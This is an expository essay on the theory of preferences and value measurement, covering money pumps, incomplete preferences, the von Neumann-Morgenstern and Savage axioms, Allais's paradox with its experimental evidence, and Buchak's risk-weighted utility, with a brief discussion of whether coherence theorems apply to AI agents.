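- *Unexploitability.* It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- *A margin.* If she prefers one thing to another, there is some small price at which she still prefers it.
- *Separability.* Whether an option is rational depends only on what she can still reach, not on offers she has already refused.
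- *Possibility.* Somebody could actually face this series of offers.
- *No luck.* If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Separability is the most controversial assumption. A *resolute* agent decides at the start to refuse every offer and then does so, even though she would prefer to swap when the third offer comes. Gustafsson objects that she would then be choosing against her own preference, even though her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, she seems to admit that the old ones were defective. Being resolute therefore lets her avoid the money pump, but it doesn't show that her cyclic preferences are rational.

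Even if we grant all six assumptions, the argument excludes only cycles of strict preference. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. This violates transitivity without forming such a cycle. Gustafsson turns it into one by using three gambles that depend on the same three events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
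|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Second gamble | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Third gamble | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

The first gamble is at least as good for her as the second in every event, and better in the third event. By the same reasoning, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. If she prefers gambles that are never worse and sometimes better, her preferences now form a strict cycle, and the money pump works.

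This extended argument rules out every chain in which each item is at least as preferred as the next but the last is strictly preferred to the first. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that a ranking without such chains can be extended to a complete and transitive one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only the absence of such chains. Full transitivity also requires an agent to have a view about the first and last items of a chain, and Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity depends on completeness.

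### Two careers and a small improvement

Economists have often defended completeness by saying that people do end up making choices, so if preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that completeness has nevertheless looked like a problem since modern decision theory began, and lists Savage and Robert Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires it. People may fail to compare two things because they describe them unclearly or lack the time to work out an answer.

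Gustafsson reasonably answers such cases by saying that completeness requires only that people would rank any two options if they compared them. They don't need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum. It is harder to answer cases where someone compares two options carefully and still reaches no ranking.

Suppose a student is choosing between law and music, and scores each career for security and fulfilment. Law gets (8, 3) and music gets (4, 7). After long thought, she doesn't think either is better. The *small-improvement argument* is a way to check whether they are equally good. If they were, a slightly better legal career, scoring (8.5, 3.5), would have to be better than music, because it is better than something exactly as good as music. If she doesn't think it is better than music, the original careers weren't equally good.

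No single value function fits her judgements. It can't rank either law or music above the other, so it must give them the same number. The improved legal career must then get a higher number than both, yet it must also get the same number as music. *Why Not Subagents*, a post about agents with incomplete preferences, makes the same point with pizza. Someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, has preferences that no utility function can represent. If the student had to choose, she might toss a coin, but this doesn't show that she is indifferent if she would still toss it after the legal career was improved.

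The argument relies on her judgement that the improved career isn't better than music. A complete ranking may still exist if she just doesn't know which career is better and a small improvement isn't enough to remove her doubt. This explanation is plausible if she lacks information about the careers, but less so if she knows all about them and still can't say how much security a given amount of fulfilment is worth.

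### Using several functions at once

A set of functions can represent an incomplete ranking, even though a single function can't. Item *a* is at least as good as item *b* exactly when every function in the set gives *a* at least as high a number as *b*. If one function gives *a* the higher number and another gives *b* the higher number, neither item is at least as good as the other.

For the careers, each function puts a weight *w* on security and 1 − *w* on fulfilment, and there is one function for every *w* from 0.4 to 0.6.

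| | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Improved law (8.5, 3.5) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Music (4, 7) | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Improved law is higher than law on every function, so it is better. Music is higher than both at 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6, so it isn't comparable with either. A large enough improvement would make law better than music. For example, a legal career scoring (8.9, 3.9) gets 5.9 at 0.4 and is higher than music on every function in the set. With a narrower range of weights, a smaller improvement would be enough.

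Any transitive ranking in which each item is at least as good as itself has a set like this, whether or not the ranking is complete. The set contains one function for each item *c*, which gives 1 to everything at least as good as *c* and 0 to everything else. If *a* is at least as good as *b*, then by transitivity *a* gets a 1 from every function that gives *b* a 1. Conversely, suppose *a* scores at least as high as *b* on every function. The function for *b* gives *b* a 1, so *a* also gets a 1 from it, which means that *a* is at least as good as *b*. These functions only restate the ranking, so the interesting theorems are about sets with a more useful form.

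Aumann began this work for lotteries in 1962. He used a single function that gives a better lottery a higher number, though a lottery with a higher number isn't always better. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok used a set of functions instead, so that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Their theorem assumes continuity and *independence*, the axiom that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change how the two rank.

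Independence can have odd results when a ranking is incomplete. Suppose a third career, teaching, has a score of (5.9, 4.9), so at weight *w* it is worth 4.9 + *w*. A coin toss between law and music has an expected value of 5 + *w*, so every function ranks the toss above teaching. But neither law nor music is better than teaching, because teaching beats law at a weight of 0.4 and music at 0.6. The student would therefore choose a gamble over a sure thing even though no possible result of the gamble is better than the sure thing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, on a sufficiently rich domain, incomplete preferences that satisfy independence conflict with a principle forbidding such choices. The paper responds by looking for a theory without independence. One could instead accept the gamble, because the toss offers a good average on any reasonable weighting.

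In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) tries to describe the whole set of functions without first choosing weights or any other form for them. Aryal starts with formal sums of items, such as "two of *a* minus three of *b*". If *a* is at least as good as *b*, then *a* minus *b* counts as a favourable trade, and so does any sum of favourable trades. After merging equivalent sums, Aryal calls the result the *ledger group*. The admissible value functions are those that give no favourable trade a negative value. They form a cone, which means that the sum of any two is also admissible, as is any positive multiple of one.

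For a finite domain, Aryal proves that one item is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the cone assigns it at least as high a number. Each new comparison adds a linear inequality and may shrink the cone, so a computer can check what a set of comparisons implies. The cone adds no information about the size of gaps beyond what was in the ranking. For the three governments, it still includes both 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, −2.

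The method has to start from a consistent ranking, because it merges the members of a preference cycle and gives them all the same number. The counting argument above shows that no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers. Aryal also writes as if discontinuous functions could represent it.

### What is the relation between law and music?

Philosophers disagree about what the student's judgements show. Ruth Chang thinks that law and music are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her argument starts with a dreadful legal career that is clearly worse than music, and improves it in small steps until it scores (8, 3). It would be strange if one small step made the two careers incomparable, so law and music must still be comparable. But the small-improvement argument shows that neither is better and they aren't equally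 good.

Broome's 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* treats the same series of careers as a case of vagueness, comparing "better than" with words such as "bald". Dreadful legal careers are definitely worse than music and splendid ones are definitely better, but for some in between it is indeterminate which is better. On this view, each function in the set is one way of making "better" precise. However we make the word precise, law is better than music, worse or equally good, so that statement can be true even though none of the three options is definitely true. Chang considers the statement false.

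Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value relations by what people may or must prefer. One thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if people may prefer either one. If law and music are on a par, one student may choose law and another music without either making a mistake. Each function then represents a permissible set of preferences.

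The same numbers can be used with all three views, and the small-improvement argument doesn't establish which view is right. The difference matters if somebody wants to settle on a single weight, such as 0.5. Broome can treat this as making a vague word precise, and Rabinowicz can treat it as adopting one of several permissible attitudes. If Chang is right, the resulting function represents law and music as equally good when they are not. Rabinowicz's account seems to fit careers best, since it explains why the choice of career can reasonably depend on the person making it, though it is less helpful for explaining why both preferences are permissible.

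### Can someone exploit a gap?

If incomplete preferences led to losses, as cyclic ones seem to, that would be a reason to fill the gaps. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with a small cost. Someone offers to swap her egg for the album, and then to swap back for $1. She has no preference against either trade, so she might accept both and end up paying $1 for her own egg. But she could also just keep the album, so Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit her.

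He constructs a stronger case, in which she again has the egg and knows all the offers in advance:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to keep it, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the last offer, she might choose either option. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for the album when she could have had it for free, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so a cautious agent would take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she pays the $1.

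In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a simple defence: the collector never chooses something worse, by her own preferences, than an option she has already turned down. She won't pay $1 for the album at the last offer if she has refused it for free, or $2 for the egg if she has refused it at $1. This removes the risks that made her pay at the start. Thornley proves that, if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices, the policy never requires her to act against a preference.

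The policy violates separability, because what she may choose now depends on what she refused earlier. Gustafsson regards the refused album as a sunk cost that shouldn't affect her choice. But separability is harder to defend here than in the coffee case. To avoid paying, the coffee drinker has to refuse a cup she wants, while the collector only has to choose between options when she has no preference either way. Basing that choice on what she refused earlier seems at least as sensible as tossing a coin.

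Thornley mainly argued against a claim common in writing on AI safety, that *coherence theorems* show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by the agent's own standards. He examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms and don't concern losses. *Dutch book* arguments, which show that certain degrees of belief lead people to accept bets they are sure to lose on, restrict beliefs and not preferences. The *complete class theorem* does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

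One critic replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it would not return to the first without being paid, because the round trip would then cost it money. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, by giving the agent a price for every move. The critic accepted that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found the definition odd, since people who describe a theorem in ordinary language rarely list all its conditions. They still disagreed, mostly about whether earlier writers had made an error, but they agreed that avoiding losses doesn't by itself imply completeness.

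Another objection is that agents who protect themselves in this way end up with complete preferences in practice. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives formal conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids foreseeable losses, using a rule for choosing among whole plans. A commenter on the paper complained that the rule just makes the agent fill the gaps in its preferences at the start instead of later.

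Thornley's policy faces a version of this problem if the collector applies it across her whole life. Suppose on Monday she chooses the album over the egg plus $1. On Tuesday she gets a new choice between the album and the egg alone. She has no preference between them, but the policy now forbids the egg because it is worse than something she refused on Monday. The more options she refuses, the more her choices resemble those of someone with a complete ranking. If she had taken the egg plus $1 on Monday, her later choices would have leaned the other way. A value function fitted to her choices would therefore depend partly on what she happened to pick first, as well as on what she values.

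## Making the differences between numbers meaningful

Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Her ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed to find out by offering her a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this example, the lottery yields Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller prefers the lottery to Bangkok when *p* is close to 1, and Bangkok to the lottery when *p* is close to 0. Suppose she is indifferent between them when *p* is 3/4. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, the lottery has an average value of 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok gets 3/4 as well.

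We could also have started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff. Bangkok then gets the average, 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 5 = 4. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1. On both scales, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff. But the ratio of Bangkok's number to Cardiff's changes from 3/4 to 4/5, so we can't learn anything about the holidays from it.

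This method assumes that a lottery's value is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from axioms about the ranking of lotteries.

### The four axioms

The domain contains every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Only the final chances of the outcomes matter, so a 1/2 chance of the traveller's lottery counts as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. This excludes any pleasure she might take in having several draws instead of one.

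Write *X* ≽ *Y* for "*X* is at least as good as *Y*", *X* ≻ *Y* for "*X* is better than *Y*" and *X* ~ *Y* for "they are equally good". The lottery that yields *X* with probability *p* and *Y* otherwise is *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Y*. For all lotteries *X*, *Y* and *Z*:

- *Completeness.* *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*.
- *Transitivity.* If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- *Continuity.* If *X* ≽ *Y* ≽ *Z*, there is a probability *p* such that *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ~ *Y*. In words, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
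- *Independence.* For every *p* above 0, *X* ≽ *Y* exactly when *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≽ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z*. As before, a shared chance of a third lottery makes no difference to the ranking.

The independence axiom needs the words "exactly when". Someone who wants to be certain of Cardiff might think any lottery with some chance of Amsterdam is as bad as Amsterdam. Replacing a prize with a better one never makes a lottery worse for her, so she would satisfy a version of the axiom that ran only from left to right. But no numbers for the prizes have averages that fit her ranking, because an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam would have to be worth more than Amsterdam, and she ranks the two equally.

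### Why averages reproduce the ranking

Let *b* be the best outcome and *w* the worst. If they are equally good, every outcome gets 0. Otherwise, set *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0. By continuity, each outcome *x* is exactly as good as some lottery between *b* and *w*, and *u*(*x*) is the chance of *b* in that lottery.

For this to define a single number, a larger chance of *b* must always be better. For example, a lottery with a 0.8 chance of *b* and a 0.2 chance of *w* is better than *w* because, by independence, replacing part of *w* with *b* is an improvement. A lottery with a 0.6 chance of *b* and a 0.4 chance of *w* is the same as a 3/4 chance of the 0.8 lottery and a 1/4 chance of *w*. By independence, replacing that *w* with the 0.8 lottery is also an improvement, and the result is the 0.8 lottery. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

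Now take a lottery that yields outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. By independence, we can replace each outcome with its matching lottery between *b* and *w*, and the whole stays equally good. Only *b* and *w* are left as prizes, and the total chance of *b* is

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since a larger chance of *b* is better, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For example, a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 1/4 chance of each other city is as good as a 5/8 chance of Cardiff. The traveller therefore prefers Bangkok for certain, which is worth a 3/4 chance.

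The uniqueness proof is short. Suppose the averages of another function *v* reproduce the same ranking. Each outcome *x* is as good as its matching lottery, so

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*)*v*(*b*) + (1 − *u*(*x*))*v*(*w*) = *v*(*w*) + (*v*(*b*) − *v*(*w*)) · *u*(*x*).

This means that *v* is *u* multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the scale is an interval scale. The result depends on requiring each lottery's number to be the average of the numbers for its prizes. If we square the expected utility of every lottery, Bangkok's number becomes 9/16 and the gaps change. The squared numbers still represent the ranking, but they don't meet that requirement. So we can't conclude from the ranking alone that the gaps in *u* are gaps in goodness.

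An interval scale also doesn't make every sum meaningful. Two holidays in Bangkok at 3/4 each add up to 1.5, more than Cardiff's 1. If we subtract 1 from all the numbers, which the theorem allows, the two Bangkok holidays add up to −1/2, less than Cardiff's 0. Sums across people have a similar problem. Two travellers may both be indifferent at 3/4 although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, Cardiff is a dream come true for one and "the best of a bad lot" for the other.

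*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states and proves the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The computer checks only that the theorem follows from the axioms as entered, and Li's continuity axiom is too strong. It requires that if *X* ≽ *Y* ≽ *Z* and *X* ≻ *Z*, then some mixture of *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*. If *Y* is *X*, mixing *X* with something worse would have to improve it, which contradicts independence. Only someone indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms. The usual version avoids this by applying only when *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*.

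### Risking death for ten dollars

Continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for $10. Many people deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny risk that a car will kill them.

They might answer that they don't think about the risk when they cross. But if they believed that no gain of $10 could justify any extra risk of death, they would always have to take the safer side of the street, however small the difference in risk and however much money lay on the other side. Money would only break ties, as wealth did in the lexicographic ranking of liberty and wealth.

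Continuity also allows death to be enormously worse than losing $10. If someone is indifferent between going without an extra $10 and taking a one-in-ten-million chance of death to get it, the gap in value between dying and living without the $10 is almost ten million times the gap between living without it and living with it. People may resist the axiom partly because such a small chance is hard to imagine.

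### Allais's paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais raised a more serious problem in 1953, which concerns independence. In a version with smaller prizes, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and receives the prize shown:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| *L*₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| *L*₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| *L*₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

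Many people prefer *L*₂ to *L*₁, because a slightly bigger prize isn't worth the risk of getting nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. They also prefer *L*₃ to *L*₄, because they will probably get nothing either way and the bigger prize seems worth one more losing ticket.

No utility function fits both preferences. If *L*₂ has a higher expected utility than *L*₁, then

*u*(2,400) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400),

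and subtracting 0.66*u*(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.33*u*(2,500).

If *L*₃ has a higher expected utility than *L*₄, then

0.67*u*(0) + 0.33*u*(2,500) > 0.34*u*(2,400) + 0.66*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.66*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.01*u*(0) + 0.33*u*(2,500) > 0.34*u*(2,400),

which contradicts the previous result.

The subtracted terms come from tickets 35–100, which pay the same in both lotteries of a pair. Under independence, these tickets shouldn't affect the choice. Without them, both pairs offer a choice between $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500.

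When Allais put a problem of this kind to Savage in 1952, Savage made the choices that violate the axiom. Savage later decided that he had made a mistake and changed his choices, but Allais thought the original ones were reasonable. One can also keep the independence axiom by redescribing the outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) does this by including in each outcome what the person would have got from the other option. Somebody then has to judge which differences between outcomes may count.

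### How often people choose this way

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky used these prizes, in Israeli pounds, and 61% of their 72 participants made Allais's choices. Later results vary widely. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding".

One cause of the variation is the size of the prizes. In an experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with a representative sample of Dutch people, 34% made Allais's choices when the prizes were imaginary and ran to millions, but only 19% did when the top prize was real and worth about $28. Another cause is how the lotteries are presented. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that 44% made the choices in the basic version of an experiment by John Conlisk, but only 11% did when he presented the lotteries in stages. Stages make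 it easier to see which part the two lotteries share, so some people may accept independence when they notice that it applies.

How common Allais's pattern is also depends on the probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, regrouped the earlier experiments. At Allais's probabilities, his pattern was 17 percentage points more common than the reverse, in which people prefer *L*₁ and *L*₄. At other probabilities, it was 3 points less common than the reverse. Their new experiment with 2,102 people also found a small effect near Allais's probabilities and a substantial reverse effect when the large prize was less likely. The reverse pattern also violates independence, so these results do not support expected utility theory.

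Some of these violations could be random errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr, Fehr-Duda and Garagnani tested this in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* by having 115 students make each choice 11 times. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so they used response times along with the choices to identify preferences that errors alone couldn't explain. In two of three Allais-type problems, more students preferred the riskier lottery when neither option was certain than when one was (52% against 37%, and 53% against 34%). The third problem showed no significant difference.

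A similar dispute concerns another of Allais's examples, the *common ratio effect*. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with the probabilities divided by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. But dividing the probabilities also shrinks the difference in expected utility, which makes random errors more likely in the second pair.

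To avoid this problem, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) asked 900 people for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues in reply that valuations can be misleading too, and favors a stricter test using choices. This test counts the effect only if the option chosen more than half the time changes between the pairs. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. Expected utility therefore describes many people's choices poorly, at least at the probabilities Allais had in mind.

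### Giving risk its own weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's choices as rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that two people can agree about how good each prize is and how likely it is, yet reasonably differ in how much they care about the worst results. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* represents this difference with a function *r*, which turns probabilities into weights.

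List the outcomes from worst to best as *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting that improvement. The function *r* never decreases, and *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a probability of 1/2 is multiplied by only 1/4.

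Suppose that $0, $2,400 and $2,500 have utilities of 0, 10 and 11. Squaring the probabilities then produces Allais's choices:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | 10.23 | 9.91 |
| *L*₂ | 10 | 10 |
| *L*₃ | 3.63 | 1.20 |
| *L*₄ | 3.40 | 1.16 |

The main reply is that such a person will sometimes pay to avoid free information. Suppose she draws a ticket and somebody will tell her whether its number is 35 or higher. If it is, she gets $2,400. If it isn't, she chooses between $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Before the draw, she prefers to take the $2,400 either way, because that amounts to *L*₂. But if she hears that her number is below 35, the gamble is worth (33/34)² · 11, or about 10.36, so she takes it. If she foresees this, she expects to end up with *L*₁. She would therefore pay a little to commit herself to the $2,400, even though she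 could have had it for nothing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because free evidence can't make her expect to do worse.

Buchak accepts that it can be rational to avoid free evidence. Her defender could also recommend being resolute, like the coffee drinker who sticks to her plan. The argument assumes that once the ticket is below 35, the prizes on the other tickets shouldn't affect the choice. This assumption is so close to independence that the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks Allais's choices are reasonable. But it does show that people who think so have to give up more than one axiom about lotteries.

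The dispute also affects the sizes of the gaps, because the same indifference can give different gaps depending on how we think the traveller treats risk. If she is indifferent at 3/4, Buchak's formula with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives Bangkok a value of (3/4)² = 9/16. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is then 9/7 times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, instead of three times.

### Comparing differences directly

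We can avoid this dependence by comparing the gaps directly. The mathematician Franz Alt constructed an interval scale without lotteries in 1936, and the textbook *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971) gives a standard set of axioms. We write *ab* for the step from *b* to *a*, and *ab* ≽ *cd* for "*a* exceeds *b* by at least as much as *c* exceeds *d*". The step *ab* is negative if *a* is worse than *b*.

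- *Ordering.* The ranking of steps is complete and transitive.
- *Reversal.* If *ab* ≽ *cd*, then *dc* ≽ *ba*. A larger gain becomes a larger loss when we reverse it.
- *Joining.* If *ab* ≽ *de* and *bc* ≽ *ef*, then *ac* ≽ *df*. Putting together two steps that are at least as large gives a total that is at least as large.
- *Solvability.* If *ab* ≽ *cd* and *cd* isn't a downward step, there are items *e* and *f* such that *ae* ~ *cd* and *fb* ~ *cd*. In other words, we can mark off the smaller step from either end of the larger one.
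- *The Archimedean axiom.* Only finitely many equal upward steps fit within any given step, so no difference is infinitely larger than another.

Given these axioms, there is a function *u* such that

*ab* ≽ *cd* exactly when *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*),

and it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so this is an interval scale too.

We construct the function by counting equal steps. Suppose the traveller adds Dublin and Edinburgh, ranks the cities from lowest to highest as Amsterdam, Dublin, Edinburgh, Bangkok and Cardiff, and judges the steps from each city to the next to be equal. The cities then get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so Bangkok is again three quarters of the way up. Solvability ensures that the domain contains enough items to do this. If she had only the three original cities and judged the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok to be larger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff,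 Bangkok could be at 0.6 or at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two methods can give different numbers. A cautious traveller might agree that the four steps are equal but give up Bangkok only for a 9/10 chance of Cardiff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method then gives Bangkok 0.9, while counting steps gives it 0.75. If she is cautious only because she dislikes gambling, 0.75 seems the better measure of how good Bangkok is for her, because that dislike doesn't make Bangkok any better.

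*Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* draws a similar distinction, arguing that difference measurement suits intrinsic value, while the decision-theoretic model suits some extrinsic values, such as instrumental value. This division makes sense, because an act's instrumental value depends on how likely its possible outcomes are, while how good an outcome is in itself doesn't obviously depend on probabilities. The paper also rejects a third model, *extensive measurement*, which treats goodness as adding up the way length does when rods are laid end to end.

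Reversal and joining are also easier to defend than independence, since they seem to follow from what "larger difference" means. Ordering is harder to defend because it requires comparing any two steps, even steps between quite different things, and ordinary choices don't reveal such comparisons directly. For example, the student who couldn't rank law and music would also have to say whether the step from one to the other is larger than the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok.

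## Assigning value to propositions when probabilities are not given

A lottery comes with stated probabilities, but most prospects don't. Suppose the traveller gives up Bangkok for a trip that will take her to Cardiff if a rail strike ends in time and to Amsterdam if it doesn't. Her choice may show that she is confident the strike will end, or that she places little value on Bangkok. We therefore need a way to work out her beliefs and her values together, from her ranking of many such prospects.

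### Ramsey's method

Ramsey solved this in 1926 by starting with a proposition the traveller doesn't care about. A proposition is *ethically neutral* for her if its truth or falsehood makes no difference to how good she finds anything else. The usual candidate is that a tossed coin lands heads. In *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) reconstructs how Ramsey built a scale from such propositions.

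We begin by checking that she believes the coin will land heads to degree one half. One prospect gives her Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, and another gives her the reverse. If each is worth its average and *p* is her degree of belief in heads, indifference between them means that

*p* · *u*(Cardiff) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(Amsterdam) = *p* · *u*(Amsterdam) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(Cardiff),

which rearranges to (2*p* − 1)(*u*(Cardiff) − *u*(Amsterdam)) = 0. She prefers Cardiff, so the second bracket isn't zero, and *p* must be 1/2.

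The coin then lets us compare differences. The step from *b* to *a* is at least as large as the step from *d* to *c* exactly when "*a* on heads, *d* on tails" is at least as good as "*b* on heads, *c* on tails". For example, if she prefers Bangkok for certain to a toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is larger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

We get numbers by setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 and looking for midpoints. If Edinburgh is as good as a toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, it gets 0.5. If Bangkok is as good as a toss between Edinburgh and Cardiff, it gets 0.75. If Cardiff is as good as a toss between Amsterdam and some better city, that city gets 2.

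Finally, we use these values to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and the trip that depends on the strike. Her degree of belief that the strike will end is then

(*u*(Bangkok) − *u*(Amsterdam)) / (*u*(Cardiff) − *u*(Amsterdam)) = 0.75.

The method requires this answer to be the same whatever the prizes are. It also needs care if she minds about the strike itself, because "Cardiff if the strike ends" is then a different prize from Cardiff in general. Ramsey used complete courses of the world as prizes, and assumed that at every level of value, any proposition is true in some worlds and false in others. Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. He instead assumes that for any propositions *P* and *Q* there is some *R* such that *P*-and-*R* is exactly as good as *Q*. For example, the right circumstances could make the end of the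 strike as good or as bad as anything else.

Ramsey never wrote out a full proof, and he assumed that people value prospects by their average value. Bradley defends this assumption because Ramsey was trying to measure belief and needed some theory of how belief affects choice.

### Savage's theorem

Savage's theory covers the same ground with a full set of axioms. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, illustrate it with a market vendor who can order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each and sell them at $2. In fine weather she sells them all and gains $50. In bad weather she sells none and loses $50, because the ice cream won't keep. Ordering is therefore an act that assigns +$50 to one state and −$50 to the other, while not ordering assigns $0 to both. She should order if

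*p* · *u*($50) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(−$50) > *u*($0),

where *p* is her probability of fine weather. Savage's theorem gives conditions under which a ranking of acts determines both *p* and *u*.

The best-known condition is the *sure-thing principle*. *The Sure Thing Principle* (2022) quotes the example Savage used to introduce it, in which a businessman is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing which. The formal axiom concerns acts that have the same outcomes in some circumstances. For example, if two bets pay the same amount in bad weather, their ranking depends only on what they pay in fine weather, so changing the shared amount can't reverse it. This is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and Allais's choices violate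 both for the same reason.

Besides completeness and transitivity, the other main axioms are:

- *State neutrality.* If one outcome is at least as good as another, it is at least as good in every state the agent considers possible.
- *Prize neutrality.* If she would rather stake one prize on fine weather than on a coin landing heads, she would rather stake any other prize on fine weather too.
- *Non-triviality.* She isn't indifferent between all acts.
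- *Fine division.* If she prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into so many pieces that changing either act's outcome in a single piece, however drastically, doesn't reverse her preference.

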